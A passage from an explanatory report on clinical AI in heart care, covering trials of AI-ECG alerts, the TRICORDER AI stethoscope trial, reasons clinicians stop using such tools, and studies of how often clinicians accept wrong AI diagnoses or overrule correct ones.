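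Awasthi argues that AI-ECG relieves pressure on echo services by showing which patients need the test. The trials give that view limited support, because they found more disease with roughly the same number of echoes, but neither found a clear fall in the total.

It is also unclear how much the extra diagnoses helped patients. Deaths within 30 days were similar in the Taiwanese trial, at 4.3% with alerts and 4.5% without. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review, points out that neither trial was designed to show a benefit such as fewer hospital stays or longer survival.

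### Alerts for atrial fibrillation, risk of death and valve disease

An alert for atrial fibrillation should lead to less testing, because a doctor can check the rhythm on the same tracing. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) reports a trial at two hospitals in Taiwan that randomly assigned 233 doctors, none of them cardiologists, to receive alerts or not. The software looked for atrial fibrillation in emergency patients and inpatients who were at risk of stroke, had no previous diagnosis and were not taking a blood thinner. It found 275 such patients among 8,857 in the alert group and 245 among 8,960 in the group without alerts.

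Within 90 days of leaving hospital, 23.3% of the flagged patients in the alert group had a prescription for a newer type of blood thinner, compared with 12.0% under usual care. That is about one extra prescription for every nine alerts. Echo orders, visits to cardiologists, strokes and deaths did not change significantly, though the trial had so few flagged patients that it could easily have missed a real effect on strokes. The added work was mainly weighing the risk of bleeding, prescribing the drug and following up the patients who took it.

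Another Taiwanese trial used the ECG to predict death from any cause. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, studied 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. The software flagged any patient with a higher risk score than 95% of a reference population. Because hospital patients are sicker than average, it flagged about 10% of them. The doctor received a text message within minutes, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023).

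Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the usual-care group had died. That is about one death avoided for every 14 alerts, but the true effect could be much smaller, since the statistical range runs from a 30% reduction in the death rate to almost none. Lin and colleagues could not fully explain how the alerts saved lives. An alert about the risk of death does not identify a disease or a test to confirm it, so the doctor has to reassess the whole patient. Several of the researchers could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

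In *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system*, Hsieh, Lin and colleagues found that flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and that spending on drugs and intensive care was higher in that group. The total cost per patient was $6,204 with alerts and $5,803 without, which they describe as similar overall. They estimated a cost of $59,500 per death averted, with a very wide margin of error.

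The ALERT trial tested a simpler kind of message, about disease that an echo had already shown. The software scanned echo results for significant aortic stenosis or mitral regurgitation, a leak through the valve between the two left chambers of the heart. When it found either, it sent the clinician who had ordered the echo a message with recommended next steps. The American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026) describes a trial at 35 US hospitals in which 376 clinicians received these messages and 389 did not. Together, the two groups ordered 2,016 echoes.

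No one had to repeat the echo, so the extra work fell on valve specialists. *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease*, a summary of the trial, reports that after 90 days a team of specialists had assessed 22.7% of patients in the alert group and 17.9% in the other group. Valve procedures had been done on 13.4% of the alert group and 9.6% of the other. For every 100 patients, the alerts led to about five more team assessments and four more procedures. Among patients with mitral regurgitation, assessments rose but procedures did not clearly increase.

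More patients died in the alert group than in the group without alerts, 43 against 18. The groups were of different sizes, but the death rate was also higher with alerts, at 3.8 per 100 echoes against 2.0 without. The American College of Cardiology's account does not explain the difference. The trial was not designed to compare deaths, and the patients in the alert group may have been sicker, but the gap is large enough to need investigating before hospitals treat faster referral as a benefit in itself. Tempus, which makes the software, and Medtronic, which sells replacement valves, funded the trial, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients*.

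### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means paying less attention to alerts because there are many and most need no action. EAGLE suggests that clinicians can start to lose interest after only a few. Over eight months, 181 clinicians received alerts about 692 patients, an average of about four each. Yet one clinician told Barry and colleagues that after a couple of alerts about patients with known heart disease, "I started almost disregarding" them. Repeated reminder emails also irritated clinicians and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with.

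The small number of alerts each clinician sees may even make the problem worse. About one in five flagged patients in the alert group received a new diagnosis. If the alerts were spread evenly, a clinician with four had roughly a 40% chance of never seeing one confirmed. The software could therefore seem useless to many clinicians even if it worked as intended across the whole trial.

The number of alerts will matter more as hospitals add AI tools. If a hospital ran five tools on every ECG and each flagged 6% of patients, as EAGLE's did, 27% of ECGs would produce at least one alert, assuming the tools flagged patients independently of each other. The real figure would probably be lower because the same sick patients would set off several tools, but their doctors would then receive several messages about one person.

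Implanted heart monitors already produce alerts on this scale. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) reviews that experience and reports that false alarms are common, often because of extra beats, electrical noise or a lost signal. Staff have less to do when someone filters and ranks the alerts first, and when the clinic has agreed on a response to each type. The Taiwanese mortality trial included some of this filtering. Only high-risk results triggered a message, though doctors could look up low-risk ones.

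### Recordings from watches and other wearables

Hospital alerts start with an ECG that a clinician ordered, but people with a smartwatch or handheld recorder can make their own recordings at any time and send them to a doctor who did not ask for them. El-Medany and colleagues found that most studies of these devices in everyday use do not specify whether a family doctor, a cardiologist or a remote monitoring service should interpret the results, or how often to check them.

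The recordings often reach the clinic as PDF files, which patients email or staff upload by hand. Someone then has to match the file to the right patient, decide whether the tracing is clear enough to read, and reply. If the clinic has not given anyone this job, a recording may go unread, and the patient may assume that no reply means nothing is wrong.

Most owners of these devices are healthier than hospital patients, so a larger share of the alerts will be wrong, as in the 1% row of the illustrative table. El-Medany and colleagues describe a study of 755 patients in which software used smartwatch ECGs to look for an ejection fraction of 40% or lower. The software distinguished well between patients with and without the condition, but only 22% to 23% of its positive results were correct. That share would probably be even lower in general use.

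False alarms are only one source of extra work. In the Apple Heart Study, which used the watch's pulse sensor to look for atrial fibrillation, few people received a notification. More than half of those who did contacted a healthcare provider, and providers advised over a third to have more tests. Mayo Clinic doctors later looked at patients who came in after an abnormal pulse alert from an Apple Watch. Most of them had tests, but only a minority turned out to have a heart condition that needed action.

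Software can remove some poor recordings before anyone sees them. El-Medany and colleagues cite filters that cut false atrial fibrillation alerts by about 22% to 25%. Other proposals include having nurses sort the recordings first or setting up a central telehealth service for heart rhythms, but no one has tested in advance whether these reduce clinicians' workload.

Payment for the review varies between countries. Some health systems have billing codes for remote monitoring, which give clinics a reason to take on the work. Publicly funded systems lack an equivalent, according to El-Medany and colleagues, so their staff have to review the recordings around their other duties.

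### Staff time per alert

Few studies have measured how long staff spend on an alert. El-Medany and colleagues write that research on wearables "rarely quantified" the effect on clinicians' review time. The hospital trials mainly counted diagnoses, tests, treatments and deaths. The half-hour figure for a phone call in EAGLE comes from one clinician's recollection, and nobody knows how typical that call was.

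The missing figure matters because, by a rough calculation, the 1,616 alerts in the illustrative example could add about 71 hours of staff time. If every 100 alerts lead to 11.5 extra echoes, as in EAGLE, 1,616 alerts would lead to about 186. Sonographers in the Tokyo trial took 14.3 minutes for an echo without AI, and cardiologists in the Kaiser Permanente trial took 8.5 minutes to report one, so each extra echo would take about 23 minutes.

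Someone also has to deal with all 1,616 alerts, whether or not an echo follows. At a guess of five minutes each, that would take 135 hours, nearly twice as long as the extra echoes. At half an hour each, it would take 808 hours. Counting only echoes could therefore miss most of the added work. Primary care clinicians would do much of that work, usually without separate payment.

A larger trial, AIM ECG-AI, may provide better figures. Lopez-Jimenez, Alger and colleagues (2025) describe the plan in *A multicenter pragmatic implementation study of AI-ECG-based clinical decision support software*. The trial covers more than 32,000 outpatient visits in five US health systems. Its alerts appear inside the electronic record during routine care, which should avoid some of the searching and phoning that EAGLE's emails caused. The researchers are also collecting clinician surveys and data on how people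 use the software. Ahmed and colleagues found no published results when they last searched, in September 2026.

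## Why do clinicians stop using AI tools?

Clinicians tend to stop using an AI tool when it adds steps to an appointment, does not connect to the patient record, produces results they distrust, or creates follow-up work they have no time for. The best evidence comes from TRICORDER, a trial of an AI stethoscope in general practices in north west London. The researchers supplied the device and trained the staff, but after a year most practices had stopped using it or used it only occasionally.

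### The TRICORDER trial

The 70-year-old woman's family doctor might use a stethoscope like this one, from the Californian company Eko Health. An app on the doctor's phone sends a 15-second recording to three algorithms, which give yes-or-no results for an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 practices to two groups. One group of 96 practices, with 701,933 registered patients, received the stethoscopes and training. The other 109, with 851,242 patients, carried on as usual. Over 12 months, 972 clinicians used the device for 12,725 examinations. The researchers counted new diagnoses of heart failure among all registered patients, including those never examined with the device.

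The rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6% lower in the AI practices than in the others, with a 95% interval from 14% lower to 2% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 22% increase. They had also hoped that GPs would diagnose more patients before they went to hospital in an emergency, but this did not happen either. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

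### Why examined patients had more diagnoses

The first headlines about the trial were much more favourable. In August 2025 the researchers presented results at a cardiology congress in Madrid for the patients whom clinicians had examined with the device. According to the British Heart Foundation, which part-funded the trial, these patients were 2.33 times as likely as similar patients elsewhere to be diagnosed with heart failure within a year. The figure was 3.45 for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 for valve disease.

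StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), a blog post by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains why these figures are weaker evidence. A computer assigned practices to get the stethoscope or not, so the two groups should have differed only by chance. But clinicians chose which patients to examine with it. A GP is more likely to use it on a breathless patient than on one with a sore knee, and the breathless patient is more likely to have heart failure whether or not the GP uses it.

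The researchers tried to correct for this by matching each examined patient with a similar one from the other practices who had seen a clinician face to face at least once. Matching works only for what the records contain, so it can't allow for how ill a patient looked in the consulting room. In a comment on the post, Florian Klinglmueller points out that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records, so the rest are missing from the comparison.

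The trial team explains the two results by saying that the device works but too few doctors used it. Based on a rough calculation, this seems to be only part of the answer. If 1% of the 12,725 examined patients would have been diagnosed with heart failure that year anyway, that makes about 127 diagnoses. The average for all registered patients was about 0.2%, but the examined patients were older and many had symptoms, so 1% is plausible. If the device had multiplied the 127 diagnoses by 2.33, it would have added about 169 more.

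Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the AI practices recorded 1,342 new cases in total. An extra 169 cases would have raised that total by more than a tenth, which the randomised comparison makes very unlikely. If the usual rate was 0.2%, the device would have added only about 34 cases, which the trial could easily have missed. Unless the usual rate was that low, selection probably explains much of the higher detection.

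### How quickly use fell

The British Heart Foundation reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices with the AI stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Pillay writes in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, a commentary on the full paper, that nearly 40% had stopped altogether. The five practices that recorded the most made 34% of all recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth of the total.

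The 972 users averaged 13 examinations each over the year, or about one a month. At that rate a GP could easily forget how the app works between patients.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) had warned in the trial's protocol that use might not last because they set no requirement for it. They planned to step in if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month at the six-month check. The average over the year was about 11 a month, even though most practices were barely using the device by the end. A hospital or health service that tracks only the average could miss the same problem.

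### Who followed the alerts in EAGLE

Clinicians cannot stop using software that runs automatically on every ECG, but they can stop acting on its results. Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with the EAGLE trial and credits EAGLE with "near-complete uptake" because the AI was part of the normal workflow. Uptake of the software was near-complete, but clinicians ordered an echo for only about half of the patients it flagged.

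A later analysis covered 165 EAGLE clinicians who had access to the AI results. It classed them as "high adopters" if they ordered an echo at least 64.3% of the times the software recommended one, according to Cardiovascular Business. High adopters were twice as likely as low adopters to diagnose a low ejection fraction. They tended to have less experience with medically complex patients, but Mayo Clinic's news release says that age, gender, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference.

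The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because clinicians who order more echocardiograms for flagged patients will find more disease. Clinicians also received only about four alerts each on average, so a single decision could move a clinician from one group to the other.

Low adoption was not always a mistake. One clinician told Barry and colleagues about doubting the validity of an alert for a patient with end-stage liver failure. Skipping the echo in such a case might be good medicine, but it would lower the clinician's adoption rate. Clinicians used to complex patients may have had more cases like this.

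For their interviews, Barry and colleagues chose the five care teams that had followed the alerts most often and the five that had followed them least. The interviewers did not know which group each team was in. Both groups made similar complaints, so irritation with the alerts does not by itself explain why some teams followed them less often.

### Extra steps

Unlike an ordinary stethoscope, the AI version needs a charged battery, a phone with the app open and signed in, a Bluetooth link to that phone, an internet connection and a clean 15-second recording. Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led TRICORDER, told Digital Health (*AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*, 2026) that some practices used the device less over time because of the extra steps and its poor connection to the patient record. Pillay adds that clinicians sometimes found it frustrating to get a clean signal.

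Some of these problems occur even without AI. Health Innovation North East North Cumbria's *An Evaluation of an Eko Digital Stethoscope* (2024) describes a small English test of 17 Eko stethoscopes without the AI functions. Half of the 14 people interviewed had no practical difficulties, but two had a battery run out, one during a consultation, and a paramedic complained about having to sign in to the app again while the patient waited. One GP predicted that people would forget about the device unless it became part of everyday practice.

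Other staff could take over some of the steps. Hinze describes a study of 357 patients aged 50 or over in which trained coordinators, not GPs, operated an AI stethoscope. It detected 12 of 13 cases of moderate or severe valve disease, while an ordinary stethoscope detected six. However, it wrongly flagged 13% of patients without such disease, compared with 4% for the ordinary stethoscope. Thirteen cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and several authors were current or former employees of the manufacturer. A practice that copied this arrangement would save GPs some work but would need to find time for a coordinator to do it.

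### Poor links to the patient record

In TRICORDER, the AI result appeared on the clinician's phone, and the clinician had to type it into the patient's record. Pillay reports that, when asked what would most encourage use, clinicians ranked a link to the record above payment. The protocol mentions such a link only as one possible remedy if the six-month check went badly.

Nuffield Trust's *AI*, which covers general practice as a whole rather than heart care, reports that GPs similarly want AI tools to work inside the patient record and do not want another "bolt-on".

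Linking an AI tool to the patient record can be difficult for reasons that clinicians don't see. EAGLE sent its alerts by email because of security problems, FDA rules and technical barriers, but the clinicians did not know these were the reasons. The record contained a full AI report, but they rarely opened it after reading the email, and some could not remember where to find it.

### Distrust

Clinicians may also ignore a tool they already have. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 clinicians in England about the automated readings that ECG machines print. Most did not trust the readings, which one called "wildly inaccurate" and another "dangerous". Several had learned early in their careers to ignore them, including one whose medical school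 taught students to work everything out for themselves.

For an inexperienced clinician, a wrong reading can be worse than no reading. One junior doctor described being terrified by a machine reading of a major heart attack that the doctor could not see on the tracing. A few clinicians did use the readings, mainly to compare them with their own conclusions.

The same people were hopeful about future AI, which they seemed to regard as a different kind of technology from the programs they ignored. Most said they would not need to understand how it reached an answer as long as it was accurate. This optimism is weak evidence of what they would do with a real product, because the interviews lasted about 20 minutes, the participants were not a representative sample, and the researchers showed them pictures from an algorithm they were developing themselves.

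TRICORDER shows how a newer tool could also lose clinicians' trust. A blood test or heart scan showed that two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. Flags that are right one time in three can still be useful, as with the ECG software described earlier. But a GP who used the device 13 times in a year might get only one or two flags, so many clinicians may never see a correct one, as with EAGLE's alerts.

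Feedback from the other practices could have helped, but the protocol's planned updates went to one nominated clinician per practice. The updates covered how many patients the device had flagged and how many of those had gone on to a specialist or started treatment, but not the share of flags that proved correct.

### Lack of time for follow-up

Even a quick, trusted and well-connected tool creates work when it finds something. In England, a GP who suspects heart failure orders a blood test, and the result determines how soon the patient should get an echocardiogram and a specialist appointment. According to the protocol, only 10% of patients complete this process on time. A GP who uses the stethoscope therefore adds patients to a queue that is already too long, and most of those flagged for heart failure will not have it.

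Some of EAGLE's clinicians also feared that the extra echo requests would delay patients who needed a scan more urgently. The clinicians had no time set aside for the phone calls described earlier.

Emergency doctors may lack time even to think about an AI tool's result. One of the English clinicians wanted to know less about how an algorithm worked because staff were already overwhelmed, so more explanation on the screen would not help that doctor.

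### Which problems training can solve

Training can reduce distrust and make some of the extra steps easier, but it cannot connect a device to the patient record or give clinicians more time for follow-up.

The Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* argues that the stethoscope will have a significant impact only if doctors use it often and receive training. But the TRICORDER protocol already gave every AI practice an in-person training session. The trainers were to install the app on clinicians' phones, pair the devices, demonstrate an examination and explain how to fix a poor signal. They also left a summary sheet beside each stethoscope. Use still fell, so more of the same training would probably not have been enough. A refresher might have helped clinicians who used the device only about once a month.

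EAGLE's training reached fewer people. Clinicians remembered hearing about the tool from their managers, but not what to do when an alert arrived. Some had no time to read the training packet, and one interviewee said the group had not seen the video. Another argued that if clinicians needed a video and a half-hour lecture to find the report, it was probably in the wrong place. Managers' enthusiasm also led clinicians to expect more alerts than they received, which disappointed them.

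When clinicians stop using a tool because they distrust it, training helps only if their distrust is mistaken. A GP who knows that two in three heart failure flags will be false is less likely to give up after the first false alarm. But clinicians who ignore automated ECG readings often have good reason to, as the many corrections at Cedars-Sinai suggest. They need more accurate software, and training them to trust the current readings could do harm.

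## How well do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Clinicians catch only some of an AI tool's mistakes, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right. In one experiment, junior doctors accepted 30% to 40% of the AI's wrong ECG diagnoses. In another, cardiologists who saw a correct AI flag for severe aortic stenosis still did not diagnose it in about one in six readings.

Both kinds of error can harm a patient. If ECG software wrongly labels the 70-year-old woman's rhythm as atrial fibrillation and her doctor accepts the label, she may take a blood thinner she does not need, which raises her risk of bleeding. If echo software correctly flags severe aortic stenosis and the cardiologist overrules it, she may miss out on a valve replacement. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI could lead them to accept fewer wrong results but reject more correct ones.

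Accepting the AI's wrong answers is the better-known problem. In *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, an editorial for cardiologists, Bittencourt (2025) distinguishes automation bias from complacency, which means paying less attention because the software seems reliable. A doctor with automation bias might report a finding from the ECG program despite being unable to see it on the tracing. A complacent doctor might overlook the signs of a heart attack because the program did not mention one. Bittencourt warns that more accurate software could make both habits worse, since people would have more reason to trust it.

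### Wrong suggestions on ECGs

The most detailed ECG experiment on this question dates from the era of rule-based programs. Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead*, recruited 30 doctors at University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. Fifteen were training as cardiologists and 15 in other branches of internal medicine. They were in their third year of postgraduate training on average, and all worked shifts in the emergency department.

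Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds, for a total of 9,000 readings across all the doctors. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct diagnoses, and 23 of the ECGs showed life-threatening conditions. In one round, the doctors saw no suggestions. In another, each ECG came with one suggested diagnosis, which the doctor could confirm or replace. The researchers had deliberately made half of these suggestions wrong. In the last round, the doctors chose from four suggestions.

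When shown a single suggestion, the cardiology fellows accepted 89.6% of the correct ones and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other fellows accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 42.3% of the wrong ones. The difference between the groups on wrong suggestions could be due to chance, but Chiu and colleagues found a similar pattern at Cedars-Sinai, where the least experienced physicians changed the fewest automated reports.

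The doctors' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On a scale of 1 to 10, cardiology fellows who read an ECG correctly rated their confidence at an average of 8.4 when the AI's suggestion was also correct and slightly lower, at 7.8, when it was wrong. The cardiology fellows were also more confident than the other fellows when their reading was dangerously wrong. A hospital cannot assume that doctors will ask for a second opinion when they most need one.

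After adjusting for experience and confidence, Novotny and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct reading were more than four times as high when doctors were offered four diagnoses as when they had no suggestion. They argue that several options stop a doctor from fixing on one answer too early. But one of the four was always right, so the doctors only had to recognise it, whereas a real program can produce four wrong diagnoses. This round also came last, when the doctors were seeing the same 100 ECGs for the third time.

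In real patients, a wrong label can lead directly to treatment, but accounts of how often this happens conflict. Bittencourt cites a 2004 study in which doctors left more than two-thirds of wrong atrial fibrillation labels uncorrected, and a third of the wrong labels led to inappropriate drugs. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes what seems to be the same study but reports that doctors accepted a quarter of the wrong labels and gave unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. Both accounts are second-hand, so neither set of figures is a safe basis for planning.

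### When checking lowers accuracy

A simple formula combines the two kinds of error. Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that are right, *o* the share of right outputs that the clinician rejects, and *c* the share of wrong outputs that the clinician rejects. Then:

accuracy after review ≤ *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term represents the correct outputs that the clinician keeps, and the second represents the wrong outputs that the clinician rejects. The total is an upper limit because a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

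Suppose a program reads 1,000 ECGs and gets 950 right. A reviewer who behaved like the Brno cardiology fellows would reject 10.4% of the right readings, or 99, and keep 851. The same reviewer would reject 69.3% of the 50 wrong readings, or about 35. Even if the reviewer corrected all 35, at most 886 final diagnoses would be right, or about 89%, compared with 95% for the program alone.

Review raises accuracy only if it fixes more errors than it introduces. If the software is right a fraction *a* of the time, and reviewers correct a fraction *c* of its errors and wrongly change a fraction *o* of its correct answers, then (1 − *a*)*c* must be larger than *ao*, so *a* must be below *c*/(*c* + *o*). For the cardiology fellows, that limit is 0.693/(0.693 + 0.104), or about 87%. For the other fellows, it is about 82%. If the software is right more often than that, these reviewers make the results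 worse overall.

| Accuracy of the software alone | Highest possible accuracy after review, cardiology fellows' rates | Highest possible accuracy after review, other fellows' rates |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 79% | 73% |
| 61% | 82% | 76% |
| 87% | 87% | 84% |
| 95% | 89% | 86% |
| 99% | 89% | 87% |

Some existing programs have an accuracy close to that in the 61% row. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared automatic readings with careful manual ones for 526 patients and found about 39% of the automatic readings wrong. Even a junior reviewer could greatly improve the results of software like that.

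The 95% row is less reliable because the Brno rejection rates come from an experiment in which half the suggestions were wrong. A doctor who often sees wrong suggestions has good reason to be suspicious, and will probably reject some right ones too. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, the same doctor would probably reject fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. For example, a doctor who rejected 2% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 950 to at most 956, which is a small gain instead of a large loss.

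When an AI is right 95% of the time, a clinician's review helps only if the clinician is more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. The cardiology fellows were about seven times as likely. But they were junior, and they read the ECGs without knowing anything about the patients. A senior cardiologist who knew that the patient had chest pain might do much better. Novotny and colleagues wanted to test consultants as well but did not have the staff.

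The formula also gives every error equal weight, which a hospital would not do. Catching one heart attack that the AI missed may be worth wrongly rejecting several correct labels for harmless extra beats. And the formula counts every rejection of a correct output as an error, even if the doctor wrote an equally good diagnosis in different words.

Evidence from outside heart care suggests that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to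 19.8%. Real breast-screening software is wrong far less often, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so these figures should not be applied to a heart clinic.

A second breast-screening experiment covered cancers that the software had failed to flag. Ten readers found a median of 71% of these without AI and 39% with it, according to Sánchez. The study was small and had an unusually high number of software errors. If something similar happens with ECGs and echoes, a missing alert could mislead clinicians as much as a wrong one.

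### ECG readers who trusted themselves too much

In another ECG experiment, rejecting correct AI answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed a study of 21 medical professionals at the University Hospital of Siena in Italy. Each reader diagnosed an ECG, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then made a final decision.

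The readers were right 59% of the time without the AI and 66% with it. The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so the readers would have done better to accept all its answers.

When a reader's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the reader kept the wrong answer in 102 of 173 cases, or 59%. When the reader was right and the AI was wrong, the reader switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 83 cases, or 14%. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may have protected readers from automation bias but made them less willing to accept a correction.

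The readers' final answers were wrong in 17% of the cases that the AI got right, and right in 29% of the cases that it got wrong. At those rates, review makes the final answers less accurate than the AI's own whenever the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. The ECGs came from a teaching collection, and the published counts add up to 840 decisions, twice the 420 expected from 21 readers and 20 ECGs. The percentages are therefore more useful than the totals, but they also need some caution.

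Campagner and colleagues examined the ECG study and six sets of results from outside heart care. In three of the seven, clinicians with AI did better than either clinicians or AI alone. In the other four, including the ECG study, the AI alone did best.

Studies often leave out this comparison with the AI alone, so they can't show whether human review improves on the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review covering all specialties, counted positive outcomes in 76 of 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. The Siena study would look like a success by that standard, because the AI raised the readers' accuracy by seven percentage points.

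### Severe aortic stenosis

Cardiologists also reject correct results from software that does well on its own. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) tested five cardiologists at a hospital in Arkansas on 200 stored echoes. An expert panel had classified 100 as severe aortic stenosis, 50 as moderate, and 50 as mild or none. Each cardiologist read every echo once with the AI's result and once without it, at least four weeks apart.

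The software, EchoSolv AS, estimates how likely it is that the aortic valve is severely narrowed, using the measurements the sonographer has already made rather than the images. It flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists identified 79.4% of them without the software and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The five cardiologists made a total of 500 assisted readings of severe cases. They missed the diagnosis in 81 of these, even though the software had flagged every one. Without the software, they missed 103.

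Most of the misses involved low-gradient stenosis, in which the valve is severely narrowed but the pressure difference across it is fairly small, often because the heart pumps little blood with each beat. Some of the usual measurements then make the disease look milder than it is. The cardiologists found 66.4% of these cases alone and 71.7% with the software. They found 94.0% of the more obvious cases alone, so the software could help most with low-gradient cases, but these were also the cases in which they were least willing to follow it.

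Their doubts had some basis. The software also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases, so a cardiologist who accepted every flag would have called those severe too. Playford and colleagues point out that these patients had signs of heart damage and may need closer attention. Those signs could justify a referral, but the valve disease was still not severe by the panel's definition.

Counting these false alarms narrows the gap between the software and the cardiologists. The study's main measure of accuracy, for yes-or-no answers, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The cardiologists scored 86.5% without AI and 88.3% with it, and would have scored 91% by accepting every flag. They lost some accuracy by overruling the software, but much less than the figure of 100 out of 100 suggests.

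That perfect score may also be hard to repeat. The software applies the cut-offs in clinical guidelines, and the researchers used similar cut-offs to define severe disease. They also left out echoes with poor images or unreliable measurements, which a hospital would still have to report. In an earlier study of American patients, the software's sensitivity was 82.2%.

Two of the cardiologists became significantly more accurate with AI and three did not. The overall improvement was statistically significant only after Playford and colleagues left out one experienced cardiologist who had not benefited, a choice they made after seeing the results. Reading time fell for everyone, from an average of 6.0 minutes to 4.5. The cardiologists also became somewhat better at choosing which patients to refer for further investigation, so some of them may have acted on a flag without changing the diagnosis.

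Echo IQ, which makes the software, sponsored the study. One author works for the company, and two others, including Playford, received consulting fees and travel support from it. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the perfect detection rate, but less of a concern for the main finding, which was disappointing for the company.

### Disagreements over stress echoes

A larger set of disagreements comes from patients whose doctors were waiting for the result. In a stress echo, a sonographer records the heart before and after exercise or a drug that makes it work harder. If part of the heart wall moves less well under stress, the patient may have coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart muscle. A program called EchoGo Pro analyses the images and classifies the risk of severe disease as high or low.

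Frings (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, analysed results for 854 patients in a British trial whose doctors could receive the AI software's report. The cardiologist and the software agreed on 512 patients and disagreed on 113. The software rejected 222 scans for poor image quality, and in the remaining seven cases the cardiologist reached no conclusion.

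| | Software: high risk | Software: low risk | Software rejected the scan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cardiologist: positive | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| Cardiologist: negative | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Cardiologist: no conclusion | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Most of the scans that the cardiologist and the software agreed on looked healthy. When both gave an answer and at least one suspected disease, they agreed in only 38 of 151 cases. They also disagreed more often about patients who already had coronary artery disease (28%, compared with 16% for other patients). Frings suggests that this is because the software analyses only the images, while cardiologists also know the patient's history.

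These figures do not show whether the cardiologist or the software was right. The two were also checking for slightly different things. A cardiologist recorded a positive result if part of the heart wall moved abnormally under stress, while the software checked for an artery narrowed by at least 70%. A patient with a milder narrowing could therefore count as a disagreement even if both results were correct.

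The software rejected 222 scans. Cardiologists failed to reach a conclusion on only ten patients, so they had to interpret most of the rejected scans without the software's help. They found signs of disease in 38 of them, a quarter of all the patients they considered positive. A hospital relying on the software as a second reader would have had no second reading for these patients.

The same study surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists about what they would do if AI contradicted them. On average, they would need to be 69% sure that a patient had coronary artery disease to ignore an AI result that indicated otherwise, and 65% sure to ignore one that suggested disease they had not found. Most would order more tests, ask a colleague or review the patient's records. Some worried about legal liability, because the cardiologist remains responsible for the patient's care.

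Busy cardiologists may do less checking than their survey answers suggest. If they did seek another test after every disagreement, the software would create a lot of work, because its answer differed from the cardiologist's for 18% of the patients for whom both gave one. Frings estimates that a one-percentage-point rise in false positives across Britain's 61,000 stress echoes a year would lead to about 610 unnecessary investigations, at a cost of roughly £1.4 million.

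### Alerts during emergency calls

When someone's heart has stopped, the person who answers the emergency call has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says and can't order a test to confirm it. They also have to send an ambulance and explain how to do chest compressions. In Copenhagen, nurses and paramedics do this job.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzed emergency calls and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, a computer determined at random whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the estimate had passed the threshold and a national registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest, so every alert in that analysis was correct.

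Dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest in 296 of 318 calls with an alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without one (90.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen. The alerts appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, but they did not speed up recognition.

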